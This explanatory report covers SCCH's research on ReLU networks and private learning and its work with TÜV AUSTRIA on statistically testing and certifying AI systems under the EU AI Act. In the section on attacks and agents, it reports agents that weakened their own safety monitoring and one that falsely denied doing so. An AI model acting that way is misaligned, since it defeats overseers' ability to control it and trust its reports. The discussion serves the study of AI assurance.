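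A small example network has one input *x* and three neurons. The first layer computes *h*₁ = max(0, *x*) and *h*₂ = max(0, *x* − 1), and the second computes the output, max(0, *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ − 0.5).

| Input *x* | Code | Output | Digits that differ from 000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 000 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 101 | *x* − 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 111 | 1.5 − *x* | 3 |
| Above 1.5 | 110 | 0 | 2 |

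Neighbouring regions here differ in exactly one digit. In *ReLU Code Space* (2020), Shepeleva, Zellinger and colleagues, all at SCCH, used this as a general rule for networks whose weights contain no special coincidences. A computer can then check whether two regions touch by comparing two strings of digits, which is much easier than doing geometry in hundreds of dimensions.

They hoped to learn something from the codes about a network's quality that its accuracy doesn't show. In one experiment they trained the same image network on handwritten digits at two learning rates. The two versions ended up equally accurate, but the number of regions containing training examples changed differently during training. The codes therefore contain information that accuracy doesn't, but the experiment didn't show which version is safer. For the link to safety, Shepeleva and colleagues relied on other researchers'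 work. Those researchers had found signs that networks with fewer and larger regions are harder to attack, and had explained why a ReLU network can be extremely confident about inputs far from its training data.

The last column of the table shows a later discovery. As *x* increases, the code first moves away from 000 and then comes closer again. *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues, 2025) calls this folding, because folding a sheet of paper also brings distant parts close together. Four of the five authors were at SCCH and one was at Meta.

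They proved that folding requires at least two hidden layers. A first-layer neuron switches on or off at a flat boundary across the whole input space, and a straight path can cross such a boundary only once. Each crossing changes a digit that never changes back, so the distance from the starting code can only grow. A neuron in a later layer can switch on and off again, as the third neuron does in the example.

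Lewandowski and colleagues also proposed a measure of how strongly a network folds. They tried it on digit classifiers and on the artificial network from *CantorNet* (2024), whose decision boundary can be made arbitrarily ragged. Folds were about as strong in larger digit classifiers as in small ones, but they appeared on a larger share of the paths between different digits. They also noted that the one-digit rule has a limit, since the codes of neighbouring regions can differ in several digits in deeper layers. A follow-up, *The Space Between* (2025), relates folding to symmetry, since two regions can have codes more similar to each other than to the code of a region between them. This work describes networks in a new way, but nobody has yet derived a guarantee of safe behaviour from it.

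### Learning from private data

Mohit Kumar, who works at SCCH and the University of Rostock, studied how to train models without revealing the training data. The standard tool is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the result barely depends on any one part of the data. In *On Mitigating the Utility-Loss in Differentially Private Learning* (Kumar, Moser and Fischer, 2023), the definition compares two data tables that differ in a single entry, by at most *d*. For every set *O* of possible results,

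P(result from table 1 is in *O*) ≤ *e*^*ε* · P(result from table 2 is in *O*) + *δ*

Smaller values of *ε* and *δ* mean more privacy. The average size of the noise on each entry is (1 − *δ*)*d*/*ε*, so halving *ε* doubles it.

Protecting a single entry is weaker than protecting a whole person, which is the usual aim of differential privacy. Kumar (2021) explains in *Differentially Private Transferrable Deep Learning with Membership-Mappings* that the presence or absence of someone's data should not allow conclusions about that person. In a table of images, one entry is one pixel. A handwritten digit in MNIST has 784 pixels, and if all of them may change, the exponent in the formula can rise from *ε* to 784*ε*.

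The method adds the noise and then smooths the noisy data in several rounds. Kumar and colleagues argue that the result stays private because the smoothing starts from the noisy data, not the originals. But the rounds stop once the modelling error is no larger than it was for the original data, and the method calculates that limit from the originals without adding noise. Their privacy argument doesn't account for this second use of the original data.

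After smoothing, the method models each class as a region of weighted averages of its examples and assigns a new input to the nearest region. The method is a kernel machine (a model based on similarities between examples), not a neural network.

On the handwritten digits, accuracy was 98.5 per cent at *ε* = 32 and 94.9 per cent at *ε* = 1. Setting *ε* to 32 gives almost no formal privacy, because *e*³² is about 80 trillion. The next table shows the effect of adding smoothing, averaged over the settings tested. The leakage score measures how differently the model treats training examples and new ones, a difference an attacker could use to find out whose data the model learned from.

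| Data | Accuracy with noise only (%) | Accuracy with smoothing (%) | Leakage score with noise only | Leakage score with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.7 | 97.7 | 0.142 | 0.027 |
| Photographs of groceries | 87.0 | 85.7 | 0.299 | 0.178 |
| Heart rates, to detect stress | 94.4 | 88.2 | 0.252 | 0.091 |

Despite the paper's title, smoothing recovered at most 0.4 points of accuracy in any setting. Its main benefit was lower leakage, but it lowered accuracy on the medical data by six points.

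The method also suits federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data, because each party only has to report distances. With the digits spread over 100 parties and *ε* = 16, accuracy fell from 98.5 to 97.2 per cent. *Geometrically Inspired Kernel Machines for Collaborative Learning Beyond Gradient Descent* (2024) describes this early scheme as ad hoc, with no mathematical theory to justify it.

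*Operator-Theoretic Framework for Gradient-Free Federated Learning* (Kumar, Brucker and colleagues, 2025), written with two researchers from the engineering company Primetals Technologies, presents a theory with a proven error bound. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the total number of training examples, so four times as much data halves it. The parties' data need not follow the same distribution, which matters for companies with different machines. On four text and image benchmarks, the method was competitive with standard federated training and in one case beat it by 23.7 percentage points. Under strict privacy requirements, smoothing recovered part of the accuracy lost to noise.

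The method takes its features from a fixed neural network that someone else has already trained. The bound applies to the kernel machine that makes predictions from those features, and the proof does not cover the network itself.

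## How did SCCH come to test and certify AI systems?

SCCH joined a certification project that others had started. In 2019 JKU's Institute for Machine Learning and TÜV AUSTRIA, a company that inspects and certifies technical products, began writing an audit catalogue, a list of requirements for checking an AI system. They published it in March 2021 with Winter, Eder and colleagues' *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021). All eight authors worked at TÜV AUSTRIA or JKU, including Nessler, who had not yet moved to SCCH. Moser, who contributed a reviewer's statement, was the only participant from SCCH.

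The first catalogue covered software security, functional requirements, data quality, data protection and ethics. It applied only to low-risk systems that learn from labelled data.

SCCH joined in 2022, according to *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper on the catalogue's second edition. TÜV AUSTRIA's *The Seal of Quality for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and Land Oberösterreich's *Österreichs erstes KI-Zertifizierungszentrum startet in OÖ* (2023) both date the three-way cooperation from 2020. The 2022 date fits the authorship of the 2021 catalogue better.

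In July 2023 TÜV AUSTRIA and SCCH opened TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture that tests and certifies AI systems and offers training. By then the catalogue contained about 300 criteria. TÜV AUSTRIA's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026) also names JKU as a partner in the venture, but TÜV AUSTRIA's *Ein Viertel KI* (2026), published less than three weeks later, names only TÜV AUSTRIA and SCCH.

### What does an auditor test?

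Certification has to establish how often a model is wrong, which the theorems on neural networks can't show. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) argue in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* that how well a large network will work can't be predicted from the training process and has to be measured, as a drug's effect is measured in a randomised trial.

They call the result functional trustworthiness: evidence from a statistical test on fresh random samples that a model meets its requirements where people will use it. It has three parts:

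- The application domain is a precise description of the conditions in which the system should work. It covers the intended use, the technical requirements for the inputs, such as camera resolution, and a procedure for drawing random samples.
- The minimum performance requirements are measurable thresholds that follow from a risk analysis. A system that inspects brake parts might have to find 99 per cent of the cracked ones.
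- The statistical test uses independent random samples from the application domain to check whether the trained model meets those thresholds.

For the moulding factory, the application domain might be all parts of one type that machine A makes in normal production. A certificate for that domain wouldn't cover machine B.

The thresholds depend partly on the developers' judgement. Schweighofer and colleagues derive them from the business case, the law and the risks, and base the strictness of the test on how much remaining risk the developers will accept. Developers could set a low threshold that is easy to pass, so an auditor has to examine the risk analysis as carefully as the test result.

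### Fixed test sets and rules on training data

Nessler and colleagues reject the cheaper option of testing every applicant's model on the same certified dataset, because information about a fixed test set eventually reaches the developers, even if nobody cheats. If a developer learns which images a model got wrong and changes the design accordingly, the next result on those images will be too optimistic. Fixed datasets are useful in research for comparing training methods, but a certificate concerns one particular model. The auditor therefore needs samples drawn after training, and someone has to label them each time.

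The same authors oppose legal rules that require representative training data. They think regulators should test the finished model and leave the design of the training data to its developers. Training doesn't give every example the same influence, so a representative dataset can still produce an unfair model. Developers may also have good reasons to depart from the real proportions, for example by adding images of rare defects.

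Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, disagrees about the training data and asks for them to be complete and balanced, because imbalances lead to systematic errors. Balanced data can improve a model, but only a test of the finished model can show whether they did. TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors also look at how developers collect data. One fault they found was that developers had imitated certain operating conditions with image filters instead of training the model on the real ones.

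### How many samples are enough?

Suppose a classifier must be more than 90 per cent accurate. The test compares two hypotheses about its true accuracy across the whole application domain:

- *H*₀: true accuracy ≤ 0.9
- *H*₁: true accuracy > 0.9

The white paper's formulas show the observed accuracy here, but that would leave nothing to test, since the auditor already knows it. The model passes if the data would be sufficiently unlikely under *H*₀, usually with a probability below 5 per cent. Schweighofer and colleagues give two results with the same observed accuracy:

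| Samples | Correct answers | Observed accuracy | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94 | 94% | 0.117 | Fails |
| 200 | 188 | 94% | 0.032 | Passes |

The first p-value means that a model with a true accuracy of exactly 90 per cent would get at least 94 of 100 samples right in 11.7 per cent of such tests, which is too often to rule out luck.

A failed test doesn't prove that the model is bad. With 100 samples, a model needs at least 96 correct answers to pass, and one with a true accuracy of 94 per cent would achieve this only about 28 per cent of the time. Wiesbrock gives a formula that limits both kinds of mistake. If *p*₀ is the highest failure rate allowed, *p* is the rate the developers expect, and each mistake may have a probability of 5 per cent, the number of samples must be at least

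*n* = 1.645² · (√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)))² / (*p*₀ − *p*)²

For a required accuracy of 90 per cent and an expected accuracy of 95 per cent, this gives 291 samples.

Stricter requirements quickly increase the number of test samples needed. To show that accuracy exceeds 99.9 per cent, an auditor needs at least 2,995 samples without a single error. Wiesbrock discusses a detector on a train that may miss at most one person in 100 million, which would take about 300 million error-free tests to show. Wiesbrock recommends simulated test cases to reduce the effort, but Nessler and colleagues allow synthetic samples only with a precise mathematical justification for the particular application.

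*Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (Albertini, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method developed by a Brazilian group. They also set a threshold first and then check whether the test result exceeds it by more than chance would explain. They tested a system that estimates free space on the cargo decks of oil platforms. It had to give an acceptable estimate for at least 70 per cent of images, and it did so for 35 of 42, or 83 per cent.

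To measure the uncertainty, they drew 1,000 new samples of 42 from the test results, with repetition, a technique known as bootstrapping. This gave a 95 per cent confidence interval from 71.4 to 92.9 per cent. They then divided the margin above the requirement by the distance from the mean to the lower end of the interval:

(0.834 − 0.70) / (0.834 − 0.714) ≈ 1.12

A value above 1 means that the whole interval lies above the threshold. The binomial test from the white paper gives a p-value of 0.038 for the same data, so the system would pass that test too. But the lower end of a 95 per cent interval corresponds to a stricter limit of 2.5 per cent, which this p-value exceeds. With only 42 images, bootstrapping was slightly too optimistic. The images are also a weaker basis than Nessler and colleagues require, because their representativeness rests on expert judgement.

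### Which samples?

The white paper uses the example of a system that checks painted metal parts for scratches to show how the choice of samples affects measured accuracy. Suppose 80 per cent of the parts are blue and 20 per cent are red, and the system classifies every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. Its measured accuracy will be about 80 per cent on a random sample from production, but 50 per cent on a sample with equal numbers of each colour.

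Both figures are correct. The first estimates the share of the factory's production that the system judges correctly, while the second gives more weight to the system's failure on red parts. Readers need to know how the auditor drew the sample to interpret either figure.

A system that has to work for every group needs a separate requirement for each one. Wiesbrock imagines a detector that misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and two dark-skinned people in 100 million. If both groups are equally common, the detector misses about one person in 100 million on average. That would meet the train requirement, even though it misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often as light-skinned people.

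One objection to the approach is that developers describe the application domain in words, which people interpret differently. For example, "normal production" may or may not include the first parts made after a machine restarts. Nessler and colleagues accept that nobody can write down a complete probability distribution for a realistic application. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore borrow a test from product liability law: how an average informed user would understand the description. This makes disputes easier to settle but doesn't remove the ambiguity.

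Wiesbrock proposes instead that the tester divide the domain into classes and assign each an explicit probability. If 3/7 of the animals in a set of photographs are dogs, and 1/3 of the dogs are black, black dogs have a probability of 3/7 · 1/3 = 1/7. The tester can then draw samples in these proportions or reweight existing results. Suppose a classifier recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Its accuracy is 94 per cent in a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86 per cent with 100 cats and 900 dogs. With Germany's ratio of four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7 per cent.

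Explicit probabilities let outsiders see and challenge the assumptions, but someone has to supply the probabilities, and a wrong number will distort the result. A factory that can draw parts at random from its own production doesn't need them. Wiesbrock's method is more useful where real samples are rare or dangerous to collect, as with people on railway tracks.

### What the auditors found

Schweighofer and colleagues list typical mistakes from several years of audits, without giving their frequency. The table shows some of them.

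| Stage | Mistake | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Developers train a model for a task that simple rules could solve | The system is needlessly hard to check |
| Application domain | They use data from German-speaking countries for a system intended for all of Europe | The test doesn't cover the actual use |
| Splitting the data | Images from one video end up in both the training and test data | The model can score well by memorising |
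| Preparing the data | They select features before separating the test data | Information about the test leaks into training |
| Choosing a measure | They report accuracy without checking precision and recall | A model can score well and miss most rare defects |
| Testing | They use too few samples | Luck could explain the result |
| Operation | They don't watch for changes in the data | Performance can fall unnoticed |

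Leakage between training and test data can be hard to notice. The white paper describes a well-known case from medical research in which researchers developed a model to detect pneumonia using 112,120 X-ray images of 30,805 patients. They first split the images at random, so images of the same patient appeared in both the training and test data, and the model could recognise patients instead of the disease. The model performed worse once they kept all images of each patient in the same set.

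By July 2023 TÜV AUSTRIA had completed certification projects in healthcare, industry and the automotive sector. TÜV AUSTRIA (2026) announced that it and TRUSTIFAI had inspected a Global Hydro system that measures how sediment wears down turbines in hydroelectric plants. SCCH has long worked on similar industrial monitoring.

### What did SCCH's earlier research contribute?

The test draws little on SCCH's earlier research. Nessler and colleagues describe its principles as well known since the early days of machine learning, and the catalogue existed before SCCH joined. Their position paper cites two SCCH works, the learning bound for moment matching and the review by Fischer and colleagues, both to support a statement that domain shift is an unsolved problem for certification. It cites none of SCCH's papers on spiking neurons, ReLU networks or private learning.

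The 2025 white paper makes more direct use of the work on domain shift. It takes this inequality from Zellinger's JKU thesis:

|error in the new domain − error in the certified domain| ≤ *d*

Here *d* is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any single event. If a certified model has an error of 5 per cent and *d* is 0.1, its error in the new domain is at most 15 per cent. The inequality assumes that the correct answer for each input stays the same. This isn't true of the moulding machines, because a reading of 465 bar means a part is too light on machine A but not on machine B.

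Schweighofer and colleagues use the inequality to justify monitoring a system's inputs after certification, when new labels are expensive. They recommend turning the inputs into features with a neural network and testing whether the features' distribution has changed. If it has, someone labels a few new examples to check whether the change is harmful. Zellinger, by then back at JKU, was one of the white paper's 14 authors.

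Retraining a model to correct a shift produces a new model, so the old test result no longer applies. The same would be true of a model adapted with CMD.

Repeated tests also increase the risk of a lucky pass. If a developer tests 20 versions whose true accuracy is exactly at the threshold, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent. Schweighofer and colleagues propose dividing the 5 per cent among the planned versions in advance. They list certifying automatic corrections for domain shift as an open problem.

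SCCH's clearest contribution came later, in a 2024 paper by Simon Schmid, Alexander Aufreiter and Nessler. The white paper refers to it for the details of how to define an application domain. All three were at SCCH in 2025, Schmid jointly with JKU. SCCH's COMET programme and an Upper Austrian programme for AI certification also helped fund the position paper.

SCCH's section of Land Oberösterreich's press document for TRUSTIFAI's launch credits the centre's experience in software quality assurance and mentions DEPS, a COMET module on dependable production software. It does not mention domain adaptation or the theory of neural networks. The earlier research gave SCCH expertise in one important way that certified models fail, but there is little evidence that it led directly to the certification method.

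### Attacks, assistants and agents

A random test can't measure the risk of deliberate attacks. An attacker searches for inputs that make the model fail, and these may almost never occur in a random sample. A model could classify 99.9 per cent of ordinary images correctly and still misclassify nearly every image that an attacker has slightly altered.

Nessler and colleagues acknowledge this limit, so the catalogue requires developers to identify possible attacks, assess defences and test the model with current attack algorithms. They leave poisoned training data, privacy attacks and misuse for future work.

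Nessler and colleagues argue that an auditor can test a chatbot's answers to a random sample of typical first questions. But a user who dislikes an answer can rephrase the question until the chatbot gives the answer they want, and this search resembles an attack. A certificate could therefore cover typical first answers, but not every answer a user could get by rephrasing.

Agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions, are even harder to sample because each action changes the situations they face next. Schweighofer and colleagues leave models without a specific intended use to future work. They expect methods for estimating uncertainty to matter when agents make real decisions.

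The 2023 position paper was more dismissive of the risks from autonomous AI. It distinguished locked systems, whose model stays fixed in use, from systems that receive supervised updates and from self-optimising systems, which change themselves to pursue a goal. Nessler and colleagues argued that scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity apply only to self-optimising systems, and that nobody was seriously considering releasing one. They did regard guaranteeing such a system's good behaviour as an unsolved problem.

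The agents deployed by 2026 weaken this argument. Their models usually stay fixed in use, so they count as locked, yet they pursue goals and adjust their actions to the results. ABC News (October 2026) reported two cases in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they show that an agent can evade control without changing its model. Whether a model is locked is therefore a poor guide to whether such risks deserve attention.

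### The EU AI Act and the market for certificates

The position paper appeared while the EU was negotiating its AI Act and urged lawmakers to make statistical testing mandatory. Its authors' organisations stood to gain from such a rule, since SCCH and TÜV AUSTRIA had opened TRUSTIFAI a few months earlier, with Doms as managing director. In TÜV AUSTRIA's *Sicherheit wird zum Schlüsselfaktor für KI* (2026), Doms's successor Michael Weberberger calls independent evaluation an economic necessity.

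This interest is more reason to doubt the claim that certification makes AI safer in practice than to doubt the statistics. Wiesbrock and the Brazilian group independently arrived at similar methods, but neither the position paper nor the white paper compares how often certified and uncertified systems fail.

The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 answers the 2023 criticisms only in part:

- Nessler and colleagues complained that the draft set no testable level of quality. Article 9 of the adopted Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, which resembles a minimum performance requirement. The providers still choose the thresholds.
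- They called the term "sufficiently representative" meaningless without random sampling. Article 10 keeps the term and applies it to training data as well as test data. Schweighofer and colleagues note that there is still no exact definition for complex datasets, and offer their own sampling method as an interpretation.
- They wanted the law to distinguish locked, updated and self-optimising systems. The Act doesn't adopt these categories, although it has some rules for systems that continue to learn after release.

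European standards bodies are supposed to supply the missing detail, but they were still working on it when the white paper appeared in September 2025. The duties for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

TRUSTIFAI already sells certification, but the white paper uses "certificate" to mean only that a system meets the catalogue's requirements. As of September 2025, the scheme was not accredited and did not count as the official assessment that the Act requires for some high-risk systems.
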